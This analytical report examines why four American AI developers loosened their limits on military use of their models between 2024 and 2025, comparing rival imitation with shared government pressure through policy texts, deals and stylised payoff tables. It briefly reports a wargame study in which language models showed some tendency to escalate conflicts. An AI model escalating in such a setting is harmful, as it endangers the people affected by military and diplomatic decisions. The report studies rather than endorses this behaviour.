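# Why AI developers loosened their limits on military use in 2024 and 2025

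## The restrictions before 2024 and the question their loosening raises

Between January 2024 and February 2025, four American AI developers loosened rules that had kept their models away from some or all military work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, deleted a ban on military use in January 2024. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced exceptions for some government agencies in June and a partnership with the defence contractor Palantir in November. Also in November, Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors. OpenAI partnered with the weapons maker Anduril in December, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

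The companies had written these rules themselves. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, treats such limits as an early form of self-regulation, and a company that writes its own rules can usually remove them without anyone else's agreement. It is therefore puzzling that four competitors loosened their limits within the same thirteen months. Either they were responding to each other or a common pressure affected them all.

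### Google's pledge of 2018

The oldest of these limits grew out of a dispute over one contract. In April 2017 Bob Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, founded Project Maven to bring machine learning into military operations. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), called first for software to take over part of the work of analysing drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. The software would find objects in the footage, sort them into types and alert an analyst. According to a Department of Defense article, the immediate focus was on 38 classes of object.

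Google won a Maven contract in September 2017 through an intermediary, ECS Federal, and the press found out in March 2018. Executives played it down as a $9 million job, but according to The Intercept (2018), the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

Employees then wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking the company to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. South Asia Citizens Wire's *USA* (2018) reproduces the letter. The employees acknowledged that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part, but argued that this made the work no less risky for Google, given its "don't be evil" motto and its reach into the lives of billions of users. More than 4,000 people signed, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). About a dozen resigned,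 although Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, put the number at "dozens".

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. She gave the backlash as the reason, according to The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018). Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles, in which Google named four kinds of application it would not pursue:

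- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

This was less than the staff had asked for. In the same text Google promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Kelleher complained that "principal purpose" left it unclear which weapons Google meant. The pledge might not have ruled out Maven, since software that labels objects in drone footage injures nobody directly.

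Still, the pledge had some effect. Later in 2018 Google stayed out of the bidding for JEDI, a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract. According to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, the company said that it lacked some of the security clearances and could not be sure the work would fit its principles. The missing clearances alone would have been enough to keep Google out, so the episode is only modest evidence that the principles cost it business.

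### Four instruments

Google put its limit on military use in a statement of principles. Other developers put theirs in usage policies or model licences, and individual contracts can add to or override any of these. The type of document determines who has to follow the limit and whether outsiders can tell when it changes.

A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, lists what customers may not do with a model. It binds customers because they accept it with the terms of service, but the developer can change it without asking anyone. OpenAI's 2023 policy banned "military and warfare" uses, and customers who broke it seriously or repeatedly risked losing their accounts. However, the policy did not require OpenAI to act against violations. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) reports that when a reporter asked how OpenAI would enforce the ban against a military intelligence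 agency that was openly interested in ChatGPT, a spokesperson replied with a link to the policy.

Resale left a larger gap in the restrictions. Gizmodo relayed a report that, while OpenAI's ban was still in force, the Pentagon had tested OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which sells its own version of them. Some OpenAI employees did not know whether the ban applied to Microsoft, according to a WIRED investigation quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Had Banned Military Use*.

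Developers can edit their public usage policies without announcing the change. OpenAI rewrote its policy page on 10 January 2024, saying it wanted to make the document clearer. The Intercept broke the news two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Palazzolo pointed out in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change had gone mostly unnoticed until then.

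Developers who release their models for download can set similar restrictions through a licence. Meta attached its restrictions to the Llama 2 licence, so they bound anyone who took the model under it. Meta alone set the terms, which it published with the model. Such licences are hard to enforce because a developer can seldom see what people do with a model on their own machines. Klyman adds that courts might find that copyright does not protect models, which would undercut a licence that rests on copyright. He expects most companies to comply anyway, because their lawyers dislike the risk. Defence contractors are companies of this kind, so the licence may have kept them away from Llama even though Meta could hardly police it.

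In its AI principles, a company states what it will and will not build. The principles don't bind customers, and the company can rewrite them on its own. Google called its 2018 principles "concrete standards" that would govern its business decisions. A later version of Google's *AI Principles* ends the list of forbidden applications with a warning that the list "may evolve". Principles are also the most visible of the four instruments, because companies publish them to be noticed. When Google replaced its principles on 4 February 2025, WIRED reported it immediately, and the privacy group EPIC published a protest, *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the next day.

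An individual contract binds only the parties who sign it, and normally both must agree to change it, but it can override a developer's general usage policy. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman explains that when a US agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, the vendor's usage policy is the starting point. Under an "other transaction", a flexible agreement the Pentagon uses for prototypes, the two sides negotiate the terms. A developer can therefore keep a ban in its published policy while granting one customer an exception by contract.

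Outsiders may never learn of such an exception. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) recounts how The Intercept had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain papers on OpenAI's Pentagon contract, which arrived heavily redacted. One version of the contract described models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation, and OpenAI insisted that it had rejected the phrase. If a lawsuit cannot settle what one contract contains, the dates of public policy changes are an imperfect guide to when a company decided to take military work.

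### Why other developers had military clauses

Limits of this kind were never standard in the industry. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and sorted their prohibitions into 127 categories. Twenty-six policies explicitly banned misinformation, but only seven explicitly banned weapons-related content, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Google's policy was not one of the seven, because its limit on weapons was in its AI principles, which applied to Google but not to its customers.

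The reasons these companies went further than most are partly conjecture. Legal liability explains many prohibitions, since more than 40 of Klyman's categories concern content that may be illegal. But it explains a military clause poorly, because making weapons and fighting wars are often lawful, as the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept in 2024.

Concern for reputation is a more plausible explanation for the restrictions. Klyman noticed that developers ban misinformation more often than child sexual abuse material, and inferred that some of them respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm. The Intercept made a similar argument about OpenAI in 2023, that working with the Pentagon could damage its public image and upset its staff. Google's experience with Maven had shown other developers what both might look like.

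There is some evidence of a safety motive too. OpenAI listed "military and warfare" under activities with a high risk of physical harm, and Khlaaf and OpenAI researchers had warned of the dangers of military use in a 2022 paper.

A company's reason for banning military work affects how the ban might later end. If the company is protecting its reputation, the work becomes less risky once a competitor has taken it and survived the criticism, because the company can then expect less criticism and staff resistance. This reduction is a legitimacy effect. A company that bans military work because its models make things up has no such reason to relent, since a competitor's decision doesn't make its models more accurate.

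### Deleting a rule, granting an exception, signing a deal

Headlines about AI companies "embracing" the military tend to group together actions that are evidence of different things. In January 2024, OpenAI deleted the words "military and warfare" from its policy for every customer, though it kept a ban on developing or using weapons. Anthropic made a narrower change when it granted exceptions that let selected government agencies do things its usage policy otherwise forbade, because the policy stayed in force for everyone else.

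A company can also sign a defence deal that its rules already permit. Google did this in December 2022, while its 2018 pledge was still in place, when it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*). It had been pursuing Pentagon cloud work again since at least 2021, according to Carpenter (2021), in *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts*. Google was therefore seeking military business again more than three years before it changed its principles in February 2025.

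The limits on military use were not always clear. OpenAI said in January 2024 that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. It told Army Technology that it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed such work. By that account, OpenAI started the work before its policy clearly permitted it. The Intercept (2019) reported that after Google left Maven, another company took over the work and ran some of it on Google's basic cloud service, which Google described as consistent with its principles.

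Anthropic and OpenAI announced partnerships with defence contractors in November and December 2024, respectively. If existing rules or exceptions already allowed these partnerships, they show rivals competing for defence customers, and fewer rules changed at the end of that year than it seems.

### Two explanations

One explanation is downward matching, in which a company weakens a restriction because a rival has weakened its own. The company may fear losing contracts to the rival, take the rival's move as a sign that the business is worth having, or expect less criticism for going second. The other explanation is common pressure, in which an outside force, such as government demand or a geopolitical change, leads each company to loosen its limits regardless of what its rivals do. Either would likely produce a string of similar announcements.

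The difference matters to anyone who wants such limits to last. If companies loosen their rules mainly because their competitors have, one that keeps its rule can hold others back, because they have no looser competitor to match and no precedent to cite. If they are all responding to the same buyer, a company that refuses may lose the sale to another supplier. The limits would then last only if the buyer changed its demands or every capable supplier refused.

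In February 2026, for example, Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that he would draw the same lines. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) said that if Google and others did likewise, the Pentagon would find it much harder to replace Claude. But *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that Altman soon said he expected at least one competitor, probably Elon Musk's xAI, to tell the government "We'll do whatever you want".

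In an early case, Google's withdrawal from Project Maven did not stop Microsoft and Amazon from taking on Maven work. Microsoft began in 2019 and Amazon in 2020, for about $50 million between them, according to Data Center Dynamics. This was a weak test of whether one company's restraint influences others, though, because both companies already dominated cloud sales to the government and did not need Google's example to decide whether to do the work.

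The two explanations are also hard to separate inside a single company. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, observed that Google could now defend a new Pentagon deal by pointing to similar ones at OpenAI, xAI and elsewhere. Google's staff had rejected that defence in 2018, and its return looks like a legitimacy effect. But a former employee told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened workers' bargaining power, which would have made resistance harder even if no rival had signed such a deal.

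Downward matching does not easily explain why OpenAI loosened its restrictions, since it moved first among the four, and common pressure does not easily explain the timing. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they already saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, despite its procurement rules. That attraction existed before February 2023, so it cannot by itself explain why the restrictions fell between January 2024 and February 2025. Something else had to change, either in what the government wanted or in what a competitor had just done.

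## How imitation between rivals differs from a response to shared pressure

Economists, sociologists and political scientists have studied when organisations act alike because they copy each other. Their theories cover most of the reasons an AI developer might drop a restriction soon after a competitor does. They also explain why the dates of these changes alone cannot show whether the first company influenced the others.

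### Why competitors copy each other

Lieberman and Asaba's *Why do firms imitate each other?* (2006) sorts theories of business imitation into two groups. In rivalry-based imitation, a company copies a competitor to keep level with it or to limit the competition between them. In information-based imitation, it copies because it thinks the other company knows more. Balzano and Giachetti (2026) still use this division, describing imitation as a way to keep level with competitors or to cope with uncertainty by relying on better-informed rivals.

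Rivalry-based imitation can make sense even when the copied move loses money. Asaba and Lieberman (1999), in *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?*, cite an older argument about American firms investing abroad, which holds that as long as rivals match each other's moves, none ends up better or worse off than the rest. An AI developer might likewise take military work it doesn't much want because it fears a rival would otherwise use the money and experience to win other customers.

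In information-based imitation, companies copy a rival's move because of what it reveals about what the rival knows. Suppose several companies each have some private evidence about whether a market is worth entering. When one enters, the others infer that its evidence was favorable. After a few more have entered, the next company may ignore its own discouraging evidence and follow. Economists call this an information cascade, and it can lead the whole group into a bad market.

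Managers also copy rivals to avoid blame. Asaba and Lieberman point out that managers seldom lose their jobs for making the same mistake as their rivals, but take the blame if they err where rivals got it right. Legitimacy works similarly, because a move is easier to defend once a rival has made it. Asaba and Lieberman discuss legitimacy alongside information, but a company that already knows what military work is worth may still wait for another to face the protests first.

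To test whether firms copy each other because of rivalry or because they lack information, Asaba and Lieberman studied Japanese soft drinks, an industry where copying was common. In 1989, three years after Suntory launched a honey and lemon drink, 28 firms introduced honey drinks. They reasoned that a firm worried about rivalry would follow firms similar to itself, while a firm short of information would follow the largest ones. They tracked 48 producers month by month between 1985 and 1991 and checked whose launches in the previous six months made a firm more likely to launch a product too.

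Both motives appeared, but in different product categories. Firms entering a brand-new category tended to follow the five largest producers, and launches by firms of similar size or background made no clear difference. In established categories, firms followed others that had come from the same industry as they had, such as beer or milk, and the largest producers had no special influence.

The pattern seen in soft drinks may not hold for defence contracts, which are a very different market. If it does, developers in early 2024 would have watched whichever company seemed best informed, because selling language models to armed forces was a new market. Military cloud computing was already established, so Google would have had more reason to match Amazon and Microsoft there.

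Competition can make companies less alike. *Competition or Imitation?*, by Barnett, Xiao and Zhou, contrasts theories of imitation with an ecological tradition in which competitors drive each other into different niches. A developer could respond to a rival's military contracts by keeping its own restriction and attracting customers and engineers who dislike such work. Rivalry therefore leads a developer to loosen its restriction to match a rival's only if it expects to lose by keeping it.

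### How outside pressure makes organisations alike

The sociologist Walter Powell used to see colourfully dressed students dash into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*. He and Paul DiMaggio wondered what made people and organisations conform like this. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, distinguished three processes:

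- coercive, in which organisations yield to others that they depend on, such as the state
- mimetic, in which they copy each other because they are uncertain what to do
- normative, in which members of a profession carry shared standards from one employer to the next

If the Pentagon got four developers to loosen their rules by offering or withholding money, the process was coercive in this broad sense, and the developers were responding to a shared pressure. If the other developers copied OpenAI because they did not know how the public would react, the process was mimetic. The normative process is harder to classify as either shared pressure or imitation, because policy staff who move between AI companies could make the companies' rules more alike without any company reacting to a particular rival's decision.

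Political scientists have asked the same question about governments. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, set out to explain why so many countries privatised state companies, opened their borders to foreign capital and became democracies in the late twentieth century. They call it diffusion when a government's decisions depend systematically on earlier decisions elsewhere. Their null hypothesis is that each government decided independently. They accept that shocks such as a change in world prices hit many countries at once, but argue that a government's response also depends on what other governments do.

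Simmons and colleagues list four mechanisms of diffusion: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Competition corresponds to rivalry-based imitation, and learning to information-based imitation. Emulation, in which governments adopt what their peers consider proper, is closest to the legitimacy effect. Simmons and colleagues count coercion as diffusion, but a government that presses four companies at once exerts a common pressure, because each company would feel it even if the other three did not exist.

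Their tests are useful because each mechanism requires different evidence. To demonstrate coercion, a researcher must identify the powerful party, show that it wanted the change and establish how it exerted pressure. The organisations that depend most on that party should also be the most likely to comply. To demonstrate competition, a researcher must link one country's change to changes by its actual competitors. Showing that the country was exposed to world markets is not enough, and neither is observing that AI is a competitive industry. If learning caused the change, visible success in one place should have come before adoption in others.

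Elkins, Guzman and Simmons applied such tests to treaties that protect foreign investors. Developing countries were much more likely to sign one when their main competitors for trade and investment had done so. Countries that borrowed from the International Monetary Fund were also more likely to sign, which may reflect pressure from the lender. So imitation and pressure can occur together, and researchers can sometimes detect both. However, the researchers had many countries to compare, and only four AI companies changed their rules.

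### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski called the difficulty of telling imitation from a response to shared pressure "the reflection problem". In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. Someone who knew nothing of optics could not tell, however long they watched, whether the image moved the person, the person moved the image, or something else moved both.

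The mathematics is short. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, starts from a model in which a person's behaviour depends partly on the average behaviour of a group and partly on other influences. Applied to AI developers, and leaving out random variation, it becomes:

loosening = β × (average loosening in the group) + γ × (outside pressure)

Here β measures how strongly companies respond to each other and γ how strongly each responds to the pressure directly. If every company faces the same pressure, each loosens by the same amount, which is also the group average. Solving the equation gives:

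loosening = γ ÷ (1 − β) × (outside pressure)

An observer sees only the combined effect of imitation and shared pressure. Suppose that one unit of pressure leads every company to loosen by two units. The companies might ignore each other (β = 0) and respond strongly to the pressure (γ = 2). Or each company might respond half as strongly (γ = 1), but also loosen by half a unit for every unit of average loosening in the group (β = 0.5). Both versions give two units of loosening, as do many other combinations of β and γ.

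The two versions give different results if one of the four companies refuses to loosen at all. The other three still loosen by 2 in the version without mutual influence, but by only 1.6 in the version with it, because the refusal lowers the average they respond to. A refusal can therefore show whether the companies influence one another, which the original changes could not.

Manski warns that researchers can use the order of events as evidence only if they already know how long influence takes to have an effect, and he found that studies usually assumed a delay without evidence for it. Asaba and Lieberman did have evidence for their six-month window, because marketing staff told them in interviews how long it took to copy a drink. Nobody has a comparable figure for usage policies. A developer can edit a web page in an afternoon, but a decision to sell to the military might take a year, so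 Google's change in February 2025 could have been a late response to OpenAI's in January 2024 or had nothing to do with it.

Manski adds that people cannot respond to behaviour they don't know about. OpenAI's deletion of its military ban was public within two days, so any competitor could have reacted to it. A secret contractual exception cannot influence a rival unless news of it leaks. Rivals may also learn of a decision before the public does, so two companies could seem to have moved together, judging by the public dates, when one followed the other.

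*Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (Manski, 2000) recommends experiments and careful questioning of the people involved about how they see their interactions, which can help distinguish imitation from a response to shared pressure. Researchers cannot randomly assign AI companies to face a competitor with looser limits, so they must rely on what companies and their staff say about their reasons. These statements bear directly on the question, but a company that acted because it was worried about losing sales has an obvious interest in citing national security instead.

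### Two developers and one restriction

To see the differences, suppose two developers each have a restriction on military work, which they can keep or drop. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 0. Dropping it brings in defence work but also criticism from staff and the public. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters.

Suppose two developers face a shared pressure: the government wants the technology badly enough that defence work is worth 6 to each of them, and criticism reduces that benefit by 4. Each gains 2 by dropping its restriction, whatever its rival does, so both drop it. One may act months before the other, perhaps because its lawyers work faster, but the order doesn't matter.

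Now suppose the work is worth only 3 and the loss from criticism is still 4. A developer that drops its restriction alone ends up at −1, so neither wants to go first. But if one does, the other starts to lose business to a stronger competitor. It then loses 3 by keeping its restriction and only 1 by dropping it, so it follows. This is rivalry-based imitation, in which the second developer loosens its rules even though the work is not worth the criticism.

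The rivalry case has two stable outcomes, one where both developers keep their restrictions and one where both drop them. In either, neither developer gains by switching alone, although two developers that have dropped their restrictions would both be better off restoring them together. Simmons and colleagues describe the same situation among governments, noting that strict regulation can last while all competing countries have it, but may unravel once one country loosens its rules for any reason. The others may follow even if the looser rule has no real advantage, as long as investors and buyers believe it does.

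This kind of rivalry needs an outside trigger. A developer has no reason to drop its restriction first, even if it expects to be copied, because it ends up at −1 whether or not its rival follows. A new government offer could change that by making the work worth more than 4 to one of them. A change in expectations would also be enough. If a developer thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is about to drop its restriction, it loses 3*p* on average by keeping its own and 1 by dropping it. It does better to drop the restriction once *p* exceeds one third, so a credible rumour could start the process with no change in what the government wants.

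The legitimacy effect reduces the harm from criticism once a rival has moved. Suppose again that the work is worth 3, and that criticism takes away 4 from the first developer to drop its restriction but only 2 from the second. The first loses 1 overall, while the second gains 1, even if keeping its restriction would have lost it no customers. Each developer would therefore like the other to go first. If the harm to the first developer also falls to 2 once the second has followed, both finish at +1, so a developer that is confident of being followed quickly might accept a short period of protest.

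Information-based imitation fits the same scheme. Suppose a developer thinks defence work is equally likely to be worth 6 or nothing. Its average value is 3, which is less than the 4 the developer would lose from criticism. If a well-informed rival then enters the market, the developer might raise its estimate of the chance of success to three in four. The work is then worth 4.5 on average, so dropping the restriction gains 0.5.

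| Why the developer drops its restriction | Result of dropping while the rival keeps | Result of keeping after the rival drops | Result of dropping after the rival drops |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Common pressure | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Rivalry | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Legitimacy | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Information | −1 | 0 | +0.5 |

A developer gains from dropping the restriction before its rival does only when both face the same pressure. In every row of the table, it does better to drop the restriction once its rival has done so, so the final outcome is weak evidence of the cause.

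Government pressure may lead one developer to loosen its limits, and rivalry may then lead the other to do the same. Suppose the government approaches only the first developer, and the work is now worth 6 to that company. It drops its restriction and gains 2. The work is still worth 3 to the second developer, which would have kept its restriction but now follows to limit its losses. A historian who studied only one of the companies would find only one of the two causes.

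The causes also differ in what happens if the pressure ends. Suppose the value of the work falls back from 6 to 3. Under common pressure alone, both developers would restore their restrictions, assuming they can do so freely, because dropping them is no longer worthwhile. In the mixed account, neither would restore them if each would now lose 3 by being the only one with a restriction. A brief surge in government demand could then loosen the rules permanently.

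### What the evidence should look like

The two explanations lead to different expectations about five kinds of evidence, though some results would fit either.

| Evidence | Expected if rivals matched each other | Expected under common pressure | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose moves the timing follows | Changes follow a competitor's change, once it is known | Changes follow government offers or world events, in any order | Several changes within a few months |
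| Wording | Later policies borrow distinctive phrases or exceptions from earlier ones | Each company uses its own words, or those of government documents | Standard legal phrases; no borrowing at all |
| Reasons given | Companies or their staff mention rivals, lost sales or precedents | They mention government needs or foreign threats, including in private | Public appeals to national security |
| Developers outside the pressure | They loosen too, if they compete with companies that have loosened | They keep their restrictions | Developers facing neither pressure nor competition keep theirs |
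| One company refuses | Others hold back, unless another competitor has already given way | Others accept the government's terms anyway | Others accept after one competitor already has |

These tests differ in strength. Borrowed wording would be good evidence that one company had read another's policy, but it may have done so only after deciding to change its own. A lack of borrowed wording proves little, because a company can copy a rival's decision and still write the policy in its own words. Public reasons deserve less weight than private ones, and they deserve the most weight when they embarrass the company that gives them.

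A company that the US government never approached, but that sells to the same customers as OpenAI, offers a better test because it has a competitive reason to loosen its rules and no direct governmental one. Such companies are hard to find. Foreign developers, for instance, may escape American pressure but face demands from their own governments.

A company's refusal to loosen its limits is the closest thing to an experiment for telling imitation from shared pressure, and Anthropic's in 2026 is the obvious case. But a refusal also changes rivals' incentives, because when one supplier gives up a contract, the work becomes more valuable to those that remain. A rival that takes the work is competing for business but not imitating, since the company it replaces has kept its limits. If rivals hold back under heavy pressure, that is good evidence that the companies influence one another. If they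 accept the work, that counts against the idea that one company's restraint protects the others' restraint, but it doesn't show why they loosened their rules in the first place.

The mixed account is the hardest to refute because almost any sequence of events seems to fit it, but it does make some predictions that could prove false. The first company's change should follow a government action, or at least something else that made military work more attractive to the company. The later companies should have known of the earlier changes, and there should be some sign that this knowledge altered the losses or criticism they expected, or what they expected to learn. If each of the later companies had already decided to take military work before any competitor loosened its rules, pressure alone would be enough to explain all the changes.

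## What each company changed, when and in what words

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) quoted the rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had on weapons and military use as of 7 January 2024, three days before OpenAI changed its usage policy. The rules are in an appendix to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, for which the researchers put the companies' models in charge of imaginary countries in a wargame. They quoted the rules while arguing that a simulation carried little risk of real harm. All five models they tested showed some tendency to escalate.

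OpenAI listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate items under activity with a high risk of physical harm. Meta's rules for Llama 2 were broader, and banned any use related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", as well as anything that falls under American export controls on arms. Anthropic's clauses barred customers from using Claude to design, market, help distribute or "utilize" weapons, or to encourage violence, but did not mention armed forces. Rivera and colleagues wrote that all three companies categorically prohibited military applications, which overstates Anthropic's policy. Under the clauses they quote, an army could have used Claude for tasks that did not involve weapons or encourage violence, such as planning its catering.

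OpenAI was the first of the four to loosen its rules, but it started with stricter rules than Anthropic or Google. Anthropic already banned weapons without banning military customers, and so in effect did Google. When OpenAI deleted "military and warfare", its rules became roughly as loose as theirs. OpenAI could therefore have been matching looser competitors even though it moved first, but there is no public sign that it had them in mind.

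### OpenAI, 10 January 2024

In its new policy, OpenAI told customers not to use its service to "harm yourself or others". Its examples included developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property and breaching the security of computer systems. The weapons ban became slightly broader, since the old item had mentioned only development.

The new wording allowed military uses unless they did harm, whereas the old wording had banned them all. The Intercept listed writing code and processing procurement orders among the jobs a language model could do for an army, and found custom ChatGPT bots that US military personnel already seemed to be using for paperwork.

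It was much less clear how far the permission extended. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use, and repeated that nobody, including the military, could use the technology for weapons or to cause injury. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the change from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left OpenAI room to support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development, narrowly defined. She thought it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command and control systems around it.

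The changelog entry for 10 January 2024 in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) mentions clearer wording and "more service-specific guidance" but not the deleted ban on military use.

On 24 October 2024 OpenAI (2024) published its approach to national security, which described a new framework for judging possible partnerships, developed "over the past several months". Its product policy and national security teams were to assess each proposed use. The company gave logistics, translation, summarising documents and reducing civilian harm as examples of work it might take on.

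A year later OpenAI wrote an approval requirement into the usage policy itself. The January 2024 wording had not mentioned approval, but from 29 October 2025 customers needed it from OpenAI for national security or intelligence uses. The version in force since 20 November 2026 extends the requirement to law enforcement. That version also bans developing, buying or using weapons, including conventional ones, but it lets OpenAI exempt particular partners from some of its restrictions, so readers can no longer tell from the policy alone what a military customer may do.

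### Anthropic, June 2024

Anthropic kept its general rules but allowed itself to vary them by contract. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June, allowed contracts with some government customers to "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic alone would judge whether a contract's limits and safeguards were adequate.

That month Anthropic announced that it was using this power to let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were fighting human trafficking, spotting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity so that diplomats could try to prevent it. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, designing or using weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

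Anthropic also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2 on its scale of how dangerous a model could be. More capable models might be graded higher, and Anthropic would have had to make a new decision to include them. At the time, it was offering intelligence agencies Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet through Amazon's cloud.

The June policy forbade one specifically military use by name, "battlefield management applications." It listed them, rather oddly, between facial recognition and predictive policing in a clause against tracking people without their consent. The ban would presumably have covered software that helped a commander follow enemy soldiers.

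Anthropic had also rewritten its weapons clause since January, dropping the verb "utilize." This was more likely a drafting change than permission to use weapons, because the June announcement still listed weapons use as forbidden and the policy also barred customers from facilitating violence.

Anthropic's announcement introduced the intelligence exception with "for example", so the company may have granted other exceptions that it did not describe.

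### Meta, 4 November 2024

Meta also kept its general ban and exempted particular users, but it exempted them from much more of it. On 4 November, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to US government agencies working on defence and national security, and to companies supporting them. He named 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Amazon Web Services.

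Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) reported that Meta had approved use by agencies and contractors, although its licence still forbade military projects. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 contains the same military clause as the Llama 2 policy, and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) repeats it. Meta's written terms therefore still ban military use by anyone without an exemption.

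Some of the uses Clegg described were mundane, such as Oracle using Llama to pull together aircraft maintenance documents so technicians could find faults faster. But Scale AI was adapting it for national security teams, for work such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", which is much closer to combat than anything Anthropic had announced in June.

Clegg wrote that countries using AI for national security were responsible for doing so ethically and lawfully. He ruled out no uses, which leaves the decision about weapons to the customer. Individual agreements may be stricter. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, government agencies and their partners can ask for permission to do things the licence prohibits, and Meta considers each request separately. Meta would struggle to enforce any private limits on a model that customers run on their own machines.

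In a later account of its national security work, Meta described some of the uses the exemption allowed. US Special Operations Command uses Llama in a chat system called SOFChat, which Meta says produces intelligence reports 18 times faster. The company EdgeRunner AI built a Llama-based model that runs on ordinary laptops, so troops without a connection can translate speech or find a safe place to land an aircraft.

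The exemption covered some allies almost from the start: a Meta spokesperson confirmed at the time that agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would also have access, according to NDTV. In September 2025, Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and European Union institutions in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025). Meta said it would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government".

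### The Palantir and Anduril deals

On 7 November 2024, three days after Meta's announcement, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon said they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir's data platform. According to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*, the companies expected Claude to help agencies sort large amounts of data, find patterns, review documents and make decisions faster, while officials kept the authority to decide.

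The deal brought in new customers, since Anthropic had mentioned intelligence analysis but not defence agencies in its June announcement. It is less clear that the deal brought in new uses. In an online discussion started by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, an Anthropic employee reported having confirmed internally that the June terms still applied. If so, the weapons ban remained in place and the deal did not loosen any rules. Sceptics in the discussion replied that the phrase "for example" left room for exceptions nobody outside had seen, and that Anthropic could hardly check how agencies used Claude on classified systems.

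OpenAI's partnership with Anduril, announced on 4 December, is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's published policy. The two companies planned to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's hardware and software to defend against drones. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* reported that they would train the models on Anduril's data about drone threats so the system could "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time".

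OpenAI's policy forbade using its models to destroy property or use weapons. Shooting down a drone destroys property and usually requires a weapon, yet the policy's changelog shows no revision between January 2024 and January 2025. OpenAI may have interpreted its ban as allowing defence against unmanned aircraft, or it may have limited the models to detecting and assessing drones, leaving the other tasks to people and other software. It could also have granted Anduril an exception. If OpenAI did interpret the ban as allowing such defence, the weapons ban it kept in January 2024 would already have been weaker than it looked.

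### Google, 4 February 2025

Google removed the whole list of applications that it had promised in 2018 not to pursue, which included both weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In *Responsible AI*, a post mainly about its annual progress report, Google replaced its principles with general commitments to bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. The post does not contain the word "weapons" and, like OpenAI's changelog, describes the new text without mentioning what the company had removed.

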